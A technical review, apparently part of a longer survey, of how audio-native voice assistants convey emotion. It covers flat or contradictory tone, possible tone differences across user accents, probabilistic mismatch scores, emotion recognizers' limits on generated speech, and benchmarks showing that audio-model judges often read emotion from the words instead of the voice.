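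The average doesn't show that the systems made different kinds of errors. A language model read the judge's written explanations and sorted the deliveries into successful, insufficient, wrong and opposite. IndexTTS2 had more successes than the other text-to-speech systems, but also the most wrong or opposite emotions. Providing the surrounding passage greatly reduced those errors. The exact shares are not very reliable, because one AI model sorted the opinions of another. But they are consistent with a separate measurement, in which the emotion in IndexTTS2's speech was less similar to the human reading than that of any other system, even though human listeners found IndexTTS2 far more expressive than the other systems.

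A system that barely expresses emotion will seldom express the opposite one. IndexTTS2 tried to express emotion more often, so it had more chances to get it wrong. Audio-native models might likewise contradict their words more often as they become more expressive. This is a guess, because no one seems to have tracked both flatness and contradiction across generations of the same audio-native model. Many audio-native models also have an advantage that IndexTTS2 lacked in its first run, because information about the conversation can reach their speech head.

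### Whether tone changes with the user

A voice assistant could answer the same question in the same words for a user with a Scottish accent and a user with a Nigerian accent, yet regularly sound a little colder when speaking to one of them. Transcripts would not show the difference. To test for it, a researcher would keep the words of the reply fixed, change only the user's voice, and compare the model's delivery.

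No published experiment seems to have fixed an audio-native model's words while varying the user's voice, although researchers have done each separately. Liu and colleagues fixed the words by having the models read out a given sentence. But they made every request in the same neutral male voice, so the effect of the user's voice remained unknown.

Luo and colleagues did the reverse. In one part of their benchmark, the user speaks the same sentence in the same situation in an amused, disgusted, angry or neutral tone. The models were free to choose their words, and a language model scored how much the text of their replies differed, on a scale from 1 to 6. OpenAI's model scored 2.17 when only the user's tone changed and 4.85 when the situation changed in everyday dialogue from a television series. The other four models that answered aloud also adapted their words less to the tone than to the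 situation. Luo and colleagues did not compare the voices of the replies across the four tones, so a model might have kept its words and softened its voice without affecting the score.

When OpenAI tested GPT-4o in 2024, it also varied the user's voice, keeping the assistant on one preset voice and generating requests in the voices of 27 people from many countries. GPT-4o did only marginally worse on knowledge and common-sense questions than when the requests used OpenAI's own preset voices, and its refusals of unsafe requests did not vary noticeably. But OpenAI scored the text of the replies, so the test could not have detected a colder tone.

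The arousal correlations in SPEARBench don't establish that a model's voice responds to the user's. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live tended to sound more excited when the user did, with a correlation of 0.25, but the words of its replies changed too. An excited user often has exciting news, and the reply will contain livelier words, so even a strict cascaded system could produce the same correlation.

The results on accents are even less clear. Thebaud and colleagues conclude that none of the models follows the user's dialect. Yet the coefficients they report relating the two speakers' accents range from 0.28 to 0.54 for the models, compared with 0.53 for humans. Either the models adapt about as much as people do, or the coefficient mostly reflects something else, such as most speakers in the data and most of the models sounding North American.

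Some tasks in another benchmark, *S2S-Arena* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), come close to holding the words fixed. They include requests such as "Tell him in Chinese that Mike will arrive tomorrow", spoken cheerfully. That sentence has few possible translations, and the model should keep the cheerful tone. If the researchers also recorded the request in a gloomy voice, they could compare the two translations. Instead, judges picked the better of two models' replies based on accuracy, expressiveness and audio quality together.

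The missing experiment would not be difficult. A researcher could record one request in many voices, ask the model to answer with a set sentence, and repeat each request dozens of times to account for random sampling. Measuring pitch, pace and loudness would then show whether the model's delivery differs between groups of users by more than chance. The closest existing result is Chen's finding that the model's voice drifted, but that experiment compared spoken questions with typed ones and did not compare groups of speakers.

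A difference in how a model speaks to different groups of users would also need interpretation. A gentler voice is justified when a user is crying, but a colder voice for a user with a particular accent would be hard to justify from anything in the conversation. Other cases are less clear, such as speaking more slowly to someone who seems to struggle with the language, which one user may find helpful and another insulting.

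### Measured faults and anecdotes

Reduced expression is the best-documented fault of the voices themselves. The evidence includes pitch measurements on thousands of replies, failures to follow explicit style instructions, and human listeners' judgments, but no one has established what share of replies is too flat for the context.

The evidence for added signals is mostly anecdotal. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4o imitated users and spoke with non-native accents, but didn't publish how often this happened. The accent profiles in SPEARBench don't show whether an accent is a fault or part of a chosen voice. None of these studies counted stray laughs or sighs in ordinary conversation.

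There is surprisingly little evidence that audio-native models speak with an emotion opposite to their words, the fault in the condolence example. Some low benchmark scores may reflect this fault, but in most published examples the words were wrong too. The only study that counted opposite emotions as a separate category tested text-to-speech software. There are not even good anecdotes of a model changing its tone with the user's gender or accent while its words stay the same. That lack of evidence means little, because the tests so far could not have detected such a change.

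## How a mismatch can be detected

To detect mismatches automatically, a developer needs to estimate how each reply should sound and how it actually sounds. Existing tools can roughly estimate both. The procedure below, which is an illustration and not a published standard, combines the two estimates into one score.

1. Transcribe the reply from its audio.
2. Use the transcript, the earlier conversation and any style instructions to estimate q(z), the probability of each delivery label z, such as "gentle" or "cheerful". This step must not use the reply's audio.
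3. Use the audio to estimate r(z), the probability that the reply actually has delivery z.
4. Score the disagreement between the two estimates, summing over all the labels:

m = −ln Σ q(z) r(z)

The sum is the probability that a label drawn at random from q matches one drawn at random from r. The score is 0 when both estimates give the same label a probability of 1, and it rises as the estimates diverge.

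### Scoring the condolence

Take the reply "I'm so sorry, that must be very hard" and the labels gentle, neutral and cheerful. Given the conversation about the dog, q might be 0.70 for gentle, 0.28 for neutral and 0.02 for cheerful. If the voice sounds cheerful, the sum could be

0.70 × 0.05 + 0.28 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.85 = 0.08

and m = −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. The table compares this with two other readings of the same words.

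| Reading | r(gentle) | r(neutral) | r(cheerful) | Sum | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.080 | 2.5 |
| Flat | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.309 | 1.2 |
| Gentle | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.603 | 0.5 |

Setting the alarm at 2 would catch only the cheerful reading, but setting it at 1 would also catch the flat one.

A fixed threshold causes false alarms when many deliveries fit. If all three labels suit "of course" equally well, m is about 1.1 however the model says it, so an alarm set at 1 would go off every time. Subtracting the lowest score possible under q, −ln max q(z), fixes this. "Of course" then scores 0, and the cheerful condolence still scores about 2.2. The score also can't detect anything the labels don't cover, so a giggle or a change of speaker needs its own detector, like the classifier OpenAI used to check GPT-4o's voice.

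### Estimating what would fit

Transcription errors depend partly on the delivery. In tests on recordings of people, *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* found that the speech recognition system that did best overall got 7.81 percent of words wrong in amused or excited speech, but 4.15 percent in intense negative speech such as anger. The transcript's punctuation can also reflect the delivery. If the software transcribes a bright voice as "I'm so sorry!", the exclamation mark may make a cheerful delivery seem more plausible and so lower the mismatch score. Yadavalli and colleagues removed periods, commas and question marks before testing how well text reveals a question, and a mismatch detector needs a similar precaution.

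A language model can estimate q, but it will make mistakes. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) examined 300 lines of dialogue in which language models had misclassified the emotion. The main sources of confusion were negations, exclamations, interjections such as "ugh", and very short replies. Some of the supposed errors were reasonable readings because more than one emotion suited the line, which is a good reason to keep q as a set of probabilities instead of choosing one correct delivery.

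The right emotion for the voice is also not always the emotion of the words. "That must be very hard" is about the user's grief, but an assistant that sounded grief-stricken would be strange. Comparing the assistant's voice with the user's doesn't solve the problem either. *EMO-Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, includes a score for how closely the emotion in a system's voice matches the user's. An assistant that shouted back at an angry user would score higher on this than one that apologized calmly.

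### Reading emotion from a voice

Speech emotion recognition can supply r. A recognizer typically turns a recording into a list of numbers that summarizes the sound, and a classifier turns those numbers into a probability for each emotion. In *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested emotion2vec, a widely used open recognizer. Its labels are angry, disgusted, fearful, happy, neutral, sad, surprised and other. A developer who wants to detect "gentle" has to train a new classifier or treat some blend of sad and neutral as gentle.

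Much of the training data comes from actors. According to *VoxEmo* (2026), the labels in CREMA-D record the emotion the actor intended, while those in MSP-Podcast record what listeners perceived. Listeners' labels are better for a mismatch detector because what matters is how a user would hear the assistant.

Isolated acted sentences also make the task look easier than it is. One of Ge and colleagues' classifiers got 99.6 percent of human recordings right in TESS, where actors read the same text in different emotions, but 50.2 percent in MELD, which consists of lines from the television series *Friends*. Recognizers also do worse on collections they haven't trained on. *SpEmoC* (2026) reports that one trained on MELD scored 38.6 out of 100 on new MELD clips but 21.0 on SpEmoC's own clips. That recognizer doesn't rely on sound alone, so the drop is only a rough guide to how much an audio-only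 recognizer's score would fall.

Differences between speakers also cause errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an audit of published recognizers, points out that in three common collections a few speakers perform every emotion, which makes the emotion hard to separate from the person. One collection has only four speakers. A recognizer may learn how those people sound when they are happy and then misread a stranger whose ordinary voice is high and lively. An assistant with a bright preset voice could set off false alarms in the same way.

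Comparing each reply with a neutral reading in the same voice should help detect a mismatch. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, the best audio language model picked the right emotion from 48 labels only 22.7 percent of the time. When models instead had to choose which of two clips expressed an emotion more strongly, the best one was right 88.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The most damaging fault in a recognizer used to detect mismatches is inferring emotion from the words. It would label the cheerful condolence sad because the words are sad, and the score would not show the mismatch. Some training data makes this fault more likely. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) notes that each sentence in the acted collection eNTERFACE'05 has wording that makes the intended emotion explicit. *The Interspeech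 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) highlights how well combinations of audio and text models did in a competition on spontaneous speech. Combining the two makes sense for judging how a speaker feels, but a mismatch detector has to keep them separate.

Listeners also disagree about what they hear. At least five people labelled each clip in MSP-Podcast, which the competition used. The competition's test set left out clips on which they didn't agree, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025). Results on the remaining clips are a poor guide to performance on borderline deliveries, which would be common in mismatch detection. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) handles disagreement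 better by training a recognizer to predict how listeners' votes divide among the emotions. If a third of listeners hear a polite voice as cold, r should reflect that split.

But disagreement among listeners doesn't explain every error. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (Dutta, 2026) gives an example in which all six annotators heard fear but Google's Gemini 3 identified happiness.

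### Misreading generated speech

The speech in those tests came from people, but Ge and colleagues also tested recognizers on generated speech, including speech from audio-native models. They transcribed human recordings, had speech generators say the same words with a chosen emotion, and asked four annotators to discard clips in which the emotion wasn't clear. A version of emotion2vec trained on human speech got 99.6 percent of the human TESS clips right but 15.3 percent of the generated ones. Among the generated clips, it recognized half of the angry ones and none of the happy, neutral or sad ones.

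Emotion2vec did better on speech from OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio, an audio-native model, but still made many errors. It correctly classified 64.2 percent of clips with sentences from TESS and 52.6 percent of those with sentences from CREMA-D. These figures may understate how well a detector would do on the condolence, because telling gentle from cheerful is easier than choosing among seven emotions.

The problem seems to arise when the generator predicts audio tokens. When Ge and colleagues used a text-to-speech system to rebuild human recordings from the recordings' own tokens, recognition accuracy stayed at about 84 percent. When the system predicted the tokens from the text, accuracy fell to about 35 percent at best, or about 50 percent after annotators removed clips with weak emotion. The waveform decoder had little effect.

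Retraining the recognizer helped mainly with generators it had trained on. A classifier trained on both human and generated speech averaged 88.7 percent on the kinds of generated speech in its training data, but 49.4 percent on CREMA-D sentences from new generators, including GPT-4o Audio. A developer would therefore need human labels for clips from the model being tested, and probably new labels after each major update.

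### Why most alerts could be false

Suppose a developer overcomes these problems and builds a detector that catches 80 percent of mismatches and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the other replies. Suppose also that 1 percent of turns are mismatched, which is a made-up figure because no one has measured the real one. In 10,000 turns, there are 100 mismatches, and the detector catches 80 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the other 9,900 turns, or 495. Only 80 of the 575 alerts are correct:

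P(mismatch | alert) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14

If half the replies were mismatched, as in many test sets, 94 percent of the same detector's alerts would be correct. A detector that does well on such a test set can therefore still send reviewers many false alerts in ordinary use.

At a mismatch rate of 1 percent, the developer would have to reduce false alarms from 5 percent to about 0.8 percent for half the alerts to be correct. The developer could also check each alert with a second detector. If that detector had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, 72 percent of the alerts that passed both checks would be correct, though the pair would catch only 64 of the 100 mismatches. Two recognizers trained on the same actors would probably share many mistakes, so human listeners are a better choice for checking alerts.

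Someone who only wants to know how common mismatches are can subtract the expected false alarms from the total, but the answer is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. In this example, a developer who believed the rate was 4.5 percent instead of 5 would conclude that about 1.7 percent of turns were mismatched.

### Emotional dialogue breakdown

Nakaguro and Yoshino built a detector for a related fault they call emotional dialogue breakdown, in which a reply makes sense as text but doesn't suit the emotion in the user's voice. They used their 4,470 acted Japanese recordings, each with a suitable written reply. To create mismatches, they replaced each recording's reply with one meant for another emotional version of the same sentence. For example, "Please take a break" might follow a happy "What should I do?" instead of a sad one. Half the examples were matched and half mismatched.

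Their detector first turns the text of the utterance and the reply into a list of 768 numbers, x. The emotion in the user's voice, c, then determines how the detector scales and shifts each number, using values γ and β that it learns in training:

FiLM(x, c) = γ(c) ⊙ x + β(c)

The symbol ⊙ means each number has its own multiplier. A small classifier uses the result to decide whether the reply matches. Nakaguro and Yoshino compared several ways of supplying the emotion and also tested Qwen2-Audio, an existing audio language model.

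| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 50.0% |
| Their detector, with basic sound measurements such as pitch and loudness | 50.4% |
| Their detector, with features from an emotion classifier | 72.0% |
| Their detector, with predicted emotion labels | 91.2% |
| Their detector, with true emotion labels | 93.8% |

Guessing would score 50 percent. The software that predicted the emotion labels was right 88.3 percent of the time, and its errors lowered the detector's score by less than 3 points. The comparison is evidence for naming the emotion before judging whether it fits, as the procedure with q and r does.

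The accuracy figures probably overstate how well the detector would do elsewhere. The detector never uses the sound, so with true labels it gets the same input for all six performers' versions of a line. Nakaguro and Yoshino don't say whether they kept sentences in the test set out of the training set. If the same sentences appeared in both, the detector could have memorized many of the correct pairings. Some of the mismatches are also doubtful. For "I have a favor to ask you", the relaxed and neutral versions have the same reply, "What is it?", so swapping those two changes nothing. No human listeners checked whether the supposed breakdowns sounded wrong.

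Breakdowns are harder to detect in less controlled material, even in text. *ChatChecker* (2025), which uses a language model to find breakdowns of any kind in written dialogue, misclassified about 33 percent of English cases and 15 percent of Japanese ones.

Another limitation is that the experiment compared the user's voice with only the text of a reply, not the model's voice. It could therefore detect when an assistant chose the wrong words for a sad user, but not when it said the right words in a cheerful tone. A researcher could adapt the experiment by keeping the text of each reply fixed and swapping in recordings of it in different tones.

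### Testing for an unlicensed signal

The score m can't detect an unlicensed signal in replies that all sound normal. That requires a test of whether the delivery helps to predict some further fact U, such as whether the model's answer is wrong. As before, T is the transcript and L is the conversation and style instructions. D is a set of measurements of the delivery. A researcher trains one classifier to predict U from T and L, trains another to predict it from T, L and D, and compares their errors on new replies:

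gain = H(U | T, L) − H(U | T, L, D)

Each H is again the remaining uncertainty in bits. If the gain is reliably above zero, the delivery carries an unlicensed signal about U.

In a similar calculation for human speech, Yadavalli and colleagues estimated that the audio added 0.20 bits of information about sarcasm, 0.46 bits about emotion and 0.38 bits about whether a sentence was a question, beyond what the words conveyed. These figures don't establish an unlicensed signal, because the classifiers had no access to the earlier conversation, and much of the added information may have reflected a natural response to it.

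Delivery can also carry information that is already in the words. *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (Min, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much pauses and word durations reveal about a sentence's grammar in audiobooks and in recorded conversations between strangers. On their own, these features reduced uncertainty about the grammar by up to 10.2 percent, but there was no evidence that they added anything once a model had the words. Similarly, an assistant might slow down when it gives wrong answers only because those answers tend to contain long technical terms. Its pace would then predict errors, but no better than the transcript does.

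The classifier that isn't given the delivery has to be as strong as possible. If it misses a clue in the wording, the delivery may seem to add information that the wording already contains. The context L also has to include the user's voice. Otherwise the test could count a gentler tone toward a crying user as an unlicensed signal.

The test also needs enough replies. In the earlier example, the pitch rises in 60 percent of replies to users marked as suspicious and 40 percent of replies to the rest. With about 100 replies from each group, a standard test at the 5 percent significance level would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A researcher who tries dozens of pitch and timing measurements will find some differences by chance and should confirm them on new replies.

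### Ruling out other explanations

One control is to have a text-only synthesizer read the transcript and repeat the test on that speech. As in any strict cascaded system, only the words can then help to predict U. If the original speech improves the prediction but the synthesized speech does not, the improvement probably comes from the delivery.

The researcher should train a separate classifier on the re-spoken audio, because a change of synthesizer can confuse a classifier even when the emotion is clear. Ge and colleagues found that a simple probe on emotion2vec's features could distinguish human clips from generated ones with 99.8 percent accuracy, but could identify the emotion with only 59.9 percent.

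After finding differences between the original and re-spoken versions, the researcher still has to show that they predict U, because two good readings of a condolence can differ in many harmless ways. *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text* (2023) found that the text of English audiobooks partly predicts their prosody, and that earlier text improves the prediction. The prosody also contains information that the text doesn't, which limits how closely a synthesizer working from text alone can reproduce it.

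A single condolence spoken in a bright voice may be a fluke of random sampling, so generating the same reply repeatedly helps show whether the model tends to make that mistake. For most of its tests, *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* generated three versions of each reply and never selected the best one. Three versions are too few to detect rare faults reliably. If a model gets the tone wrong in 2 percent of versions, three versions have only about a 6 percent chance of including a bad one, and it takes about 150 to raise that chance to 95 percent.

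The prompts need to vary too. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* compared how well 15 voice systems responded to users' recordings and to transcripts of the same words, using one set of nine scenarios and another of ten. Nine of the systems responded better to the recordings in one set but better to the transcripts in the other.

Blinded human listeners can check whether a mismatch is audible. Raters for *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* heard clips from different systems in random order, without knowing which system had produced them, and at least three people rated each clip. It would also help to have one group read the conversation and describe how the reply should sound, while another hears only the reply and describes how it does sound. The second group would still hear the words, so the researcher could filter the recording to make them unintelligible while keeping the melody and rhythm. If listeners hear nothing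 unusual, the reply probably has no obvious mismatch, but it could still contain an unwarranted signal too faint for them to notice.

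## Whether audio models can judge delivery

Most large evaluations use an audio judge, a model that receives a recording and written scoring instructions. *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025) instructs the judge to list what a style request requires, give a 1 if the spoken words differ from the set text, and otherwise rate the style from 2 to 5. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge in their test of style instructions and told it to tie its analysis to specific timestamps to reduce hallucination.

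Like an emotion recognizer, a judge may infer the delivery from the words. It would then judge most ordinary replies correctly but miss mismatches, such as a condolence spoken cheerfully. If 1 percent of replies contain a mismatch, a judge that approves everything agrees with careful listeners 99 percent of the time and finds no mismatches. High agreement with human ratings is therefore weak evidence that a judge uses the sound.

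*Hearing Between the Lines* (2026) compared an audio judge with a language model that read only transcripts. On two collections of spoken replies, SpeakBench and S2S-Arena, the transcript-only model matched the original labels at least as well as the audio judge. Either the audio judge made little use of the sound, or the labels depended mostly on the words. In both cases, a good score on these collections doesn't show that a judge can assess delivery.

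### Recordings whose words and voice conflict

Recordings are more informative when the words suggest one answer and the voice suggests another. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of such recordings called EMIS. GPT-4.5 wrote 104 sentences that were angry, happy, sad or neutral. Some of the emotional sentences named the emotion ("I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!") and others only implied it. Three text-to-speech systems each spoke every sentence in an angry, a happy, a sad and a neutral voice, producing 1,248 clips. Four audio language models were told to name the emotion from the tone of voice alone and ignore the meaning of the words.

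When the sentence named an emotion, the models chose the emotion of the voice for 25 to 29 percent of clips and the emotion of the words for 80 to 100 percent. The voice matched the words in a quarter of the clips, so a model that always followed the words would score 25 percent on the voice, the same as one guessing among four options. Audio Flamingo 3 always followed the words on the clips from one of the text-to-speech systems.

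The emotion in the synthetic voices was often unclear. Forty listeners identified the intended emotion in 39 to 62 percent of the synthetic clips, depending on the system, and in 71 percent of real recordings, so no model could have scored close to 100 percent. But an ordinary emotion recognizer that worked from the sound got about half of the clips right, so the recordings contained information that the audio language models weren't using.

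Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, used existing recordings of people to build LISTEN, a test with 7,939 multiple-choice questions about emotion in four situations. They tested six models, one of them with text only. The table gives the range of scores for the other five with audio alone, next to the score for always choosing the most common answer.

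| Recordings | Accuracy of five models | Always choosing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 16.5–34.9% | 16.9% |
| Words and voice agree | 30.7–42.4% | 26.5% |
| Words and voice conflict | 35.8–38.5% | 39.0% |
| Laughs, sighs and other sounds without words | 15.7–22.7% | 32.6% |

The conflicting recordings were sarcastic lines from television shows, and the models labelled most of them "ridicule" or "frustration". Chen and colleagues conclude that the models detect the conflict but can't identify the emotion behind it. If so, the models could do most of what mismatch detection requires. But they may not have needed the voice, because a scripted sarcastic line may be recognizable from its wording.

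Adding a transcript to the audio had mixed effects. On neutral sentences spoken with emotion, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 34.9 to 41.7 percent, while Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 34.0 to 19.8 percent. Giving a judge the transcript may therefore make it less sensitive to the voice.

*Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026) presents VoxParadox, a test in which speakers make plainly false claims about their own speech. For example, someone who sounds elderly claims to be a child, or several people insist that only one person is speaking. The test has ten tasks with 200 examples each, covering age, gender, emotion, pitch, volume, speed, vocal range, intonation, speaker identity and the number of speakers. One score counts the answers that match the voice, and another counts those that match the false claim.

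Averaged over 12 models, 15 percent of answers matched the voice and 64 percent matched the words. For GPT-4o Audio, 9 percent matched the voice and 82 percent matched the words. On the emotion task, which is the closest to the cheerful condolence, nine of the 12 models scored 6 percent or less. But Kimi-Audio scored 79 percent, so following the words isn't inevitable.

Pang and colleagues also played the recordings backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves properties such as pitch and loudness. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy rose from 17 to 39 percent, and the share of its answers that matched the false claim fell from 69 to 29 percent. The model could use the sound to some extent, but the words interfered. Changing how the model received audio and retraining it on other data raised its accuracy on the normal recordings to 65 percent.

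People rarely describe their own voices, so VoxParadox exaggerates how much words mislead a judge in practice. In EMIS, too, the words had less influence when they only implied an emotion, as a condolence does. Audio Flamingo 3 followed the words in 66 to 83 percent of those clips, compared with at least 93 percent when the sentence named the emotion.

Newer models use the sound better, though the progress is uneven. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19 open models on 92 tasks. They measured what a recording adds to its words by replacing it with a synthetic reading of the transcript:

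recording gain = accuracy with the original recording − accuracy with the synthetic reading

On questions about the recording as a whole, such as the speaker's emotion, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 27.7 percentage points from the original recording, while the open models gained 9.8 on average. On questions about patterns within a recording, such as which word the speaker stressed, Gemini gained 26.4 points and the open models averaged 3.1. A developer who uses the best open model from 2025 as a judge therefore has less reason to trust its judgments than one who uses Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even Gemini got only about three quarters of these questions right.

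Other recent models have the opposite problem of reporting things that aren't in the voice. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a speaker was in pain. When the speaker described the pain, the models were nearly always right, but on neutral sentences they did no better than chance. OpenAI's gpt-realtime labeled 85 percent of the neutral clips without pain as "pain". A judge with this bias would flag false mismatches rather than miss real ones. Researchers have also started to examine models' internals to learn why words outweigh delivery, as in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026).

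### Comparing two recordings

Many evaluations ask a judge which of two recordings better fits an instruction, rather than which emotion a recording conveys. *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this task on 5,175 pairs of recordings that differed in style, speaking rate, emphasis, or the speaker's age or gender. The judge had to choose the first recording, the second, or a tie. Five models averaged 47 percent, compared with 79 percent for humans. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 61.5 percent.

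Most of the gap came from ties, where both recordings fitted the requested style or neither did. When one recording fitted better, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 79 percent of the time, not far below the human 86 percent. On ties, it was right only 18 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for people, and GPT-4o Audio recognized under 4 percent of them. If two condolences were both suitably gentle, judges like these would usually still name a winner, and someone reading the results might conclude that the other had a fault.

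Jeon and colleagues also report that judges rely heavily on the words when assessing style. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84 percent of style pairs right when both recordings contained the same sentence, but 37 percent when the sentences differed. Much of this drop could instead come from trouble recognizing ties, which were concentrated among the pairs with different sentences. SpeechJudge, a model built for rating speech, recognized fewer than 2 percent of style ties but got 66 percent of the same-sentence pairs right, so most of those pairs must have had a winner.

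The order of the recordings mattered as well. SpeechJudge's accuracy was 29 points higher when the better recording came second.

These results give some support to the judge scores of Liu and colleagues. Their judge also compared two readings of the same sentence, and it was a newer Gemini model than the one that did well on that task here. If the judge declares too few ties, its individual verdicts would be unreliable, but undeserved wins and losses should partly cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. The average scores are therefore more trustworthy than any single verdict that a reading was too flat.

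### The same words from a different user

A judge also has to know what delivery the conversation calls for, and this often depends on how the user sounded. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tests this with "counterfactual audits". Each audit has one transcript of the user's words, two recordings of it in different tones, and two spoken replies, each suited to one of the tones. Since the words are the same, a judge can't choose the right reply for both recordings without using the voice.

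In the normal version, the judge receives one recording of the user and picks the better reply. In a matching version, it receives both recordings and both replies and matches each reply to a recording. Guessing scores 50 percent in either version. Miller and colleagues used 189 short remarks and 500 longer conversations. In the longer conversations, the user becomes frustrated at one of two points, and the right reply depends on which. The table shows accuracy when the prompt told the judge to pay attention to the user's emotion.

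| Judge | Short remark, normal | Short remark, matching | Conversation, normal | Conversation, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% | 51.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7% | 83.1% | 53.0% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 55.9% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.1% | 54.1% | 51.1% | 48.4% |
| Median person | 63.0% | – | 90.0% | – |

Seven students scored only 54 to 72 percent on the short remarks, so the models' low scores there may partly reflect ambiguous recordings or replies. The evidence against the models is much stronger for the conversations, because every person who tried that task got at least 87 percent right, while no model did much better than guessing in the normal version.

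The Gemini models could often tell the two tones apart when they received both recordings, but they used tone poorly when they received only one. To find out why, Miller and colleagues ran two checks on each judge. In one, they asked it to name the user's emotion. In the other, they told it the emotion and asked it to pick the better reply. When Gemini 3 Pro passed both checks on a short remark, it still picked the wrong reply in the normal task 26 percent of the time. GPT-4o more often failed to identify the emotion. Replacing the synthetic user voices with human recordings produced a very similar pattern of failures.

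The matching results are another reason to compare a reply with a neutral reading in the same voice. But the audits varied the user's voice, not the assistant's, so a developer would have to test whether matching also helps when judging the assistant's voice.

### Style hallucination and a judge in stages

In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for spoken replies. They wanted gpt-audio, an OpenAI audio model, to score how well a reply suited the user in wording and tone. When they read its reasoning, they found that it often guessed the tone from the words and then treated that guess as something in the recording. They call this style hallucination.

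Their solution divides the work so that the model giving the score never processes the audio.

1. Speech recognition software transcribes the user and the reply.
2. Specialized models label the user's emotion, sarcasm, age group and gender. Another model, AudioReasoner, describes the tone of the reply in a few words, under instructions to ignore what the speaker says.
3. A text model reads the transcripts, labels and description, and gives a score from 1 to 5.

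The models that label the user's voice could still infer emotion from the words. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues trained them on sentences spoken in several styles, a method they call PolyTone training. For example, "I just bumped into my ex" might appear once in a surprised voice and once in a sad one. Because the words are identical, the model has to use the sound to predict the correct label.

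Yang and colleagues collected replies to 200 prompts in each of four categories and had three experts score every reply. The table shows the correlation between each judge's scores and the experts' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| gpt-audio | 0.618 |
| Staged judge, without PolyTone training | 0.701 |
| Staged judge, with PolyTone training | 0.723 |
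| Staged judge, given the user's true labels | 0.776 |
| Staged judge, given the user's true labels but no description of the reply's tone | 0.757 |

Dividing the work helped more than PolyTone training, which added only 0.022 on average, though more for emotion and sarcasm. The last row matters most for judging an assistant's delivery. A judge given no information about how the reply sounded reached 0.757, and a description of its tone added only 0.019. Most of the agreement therefore came from judging whether the words suited the user. Many of the replies had unsuitable words, including some that Yang and colleagues had deliberately made bad, and a judge can recognize those without sound.

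A smaller comparison isolates delivery better because four text-to-speech systems spoke replies with the same words. The staged judge ranked the systems in the same order as the experts did. But the experts' average scores differed by up to 0.50 points and the judge's by only 0.19, so the judge seems to have underestimated how much delivery mattered to listeners. The matching order is encouraging for comparing whole systems, but it doesn't show that the judge would catch one condolence spoken cheerfully among thousands of ordinary replies.

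A staged judge also depends completely on its labels. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, gave six audio judges a recording with a false emotion label, presented as a classifier's output. Five of them identified the emotion correctly in 10 percent of cases or fewer. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 47 percent with the audio alone to 10 percent. False language labels had almost no effect on judges that could reliably recognize the language themselves. A judge can apparently reject a wrong label only if it can recognize the property on its own. The text model at the end of the ParaS2S pipeline has no audio to check labels against, so a wrong label directly affects the score. Yang and colleagues also use a faster copy of this judge to train a speech model with reinforcement learning, so the speech model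 would learn from such errors.

### What a judge should pass

Before treating a judge's scores as evidence of a mismatch, a developer should check that the verdict changes when only the delivery changes. One way is to record a few hundred replies twice with the same words, once in a delivery that listeners accept and once in a delivery they reject. A pair counts as correct only if the judge approves the first recording and flags the second:

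pair accuracy = pairs with both verdicts correct / all pairs

A judge that uses only the words gives both recordings the same verdict and scores 0 percent, although half of its individual verdicts are correct. Tossing a coin for each recording would score 25 percent. The developer should also have a text model rate transcripts of the same ordinary replies that the judge rated. If the text model agrees with listeners as well as the judge does, the judge's agreement with them is no evidence that it can assess delivery.

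The reverse test keeps the delivery and changes the words. The judge should describe a bright voice as bright whether the words announce a prize or a death, even if it rates the brightness as suitable for only one of them.

A judge must also avoid flagging acceptable variation in delivery. It should approve both a soft, slow condolence and a plain, steady one, and call them a tie if asked to compare them. To be 95 percent confident that a judge's false-alarm rate is below the 0.8 percent needed in the earlier example, a developer would have to test it on about 375 acceptable replies and get no false alarms.

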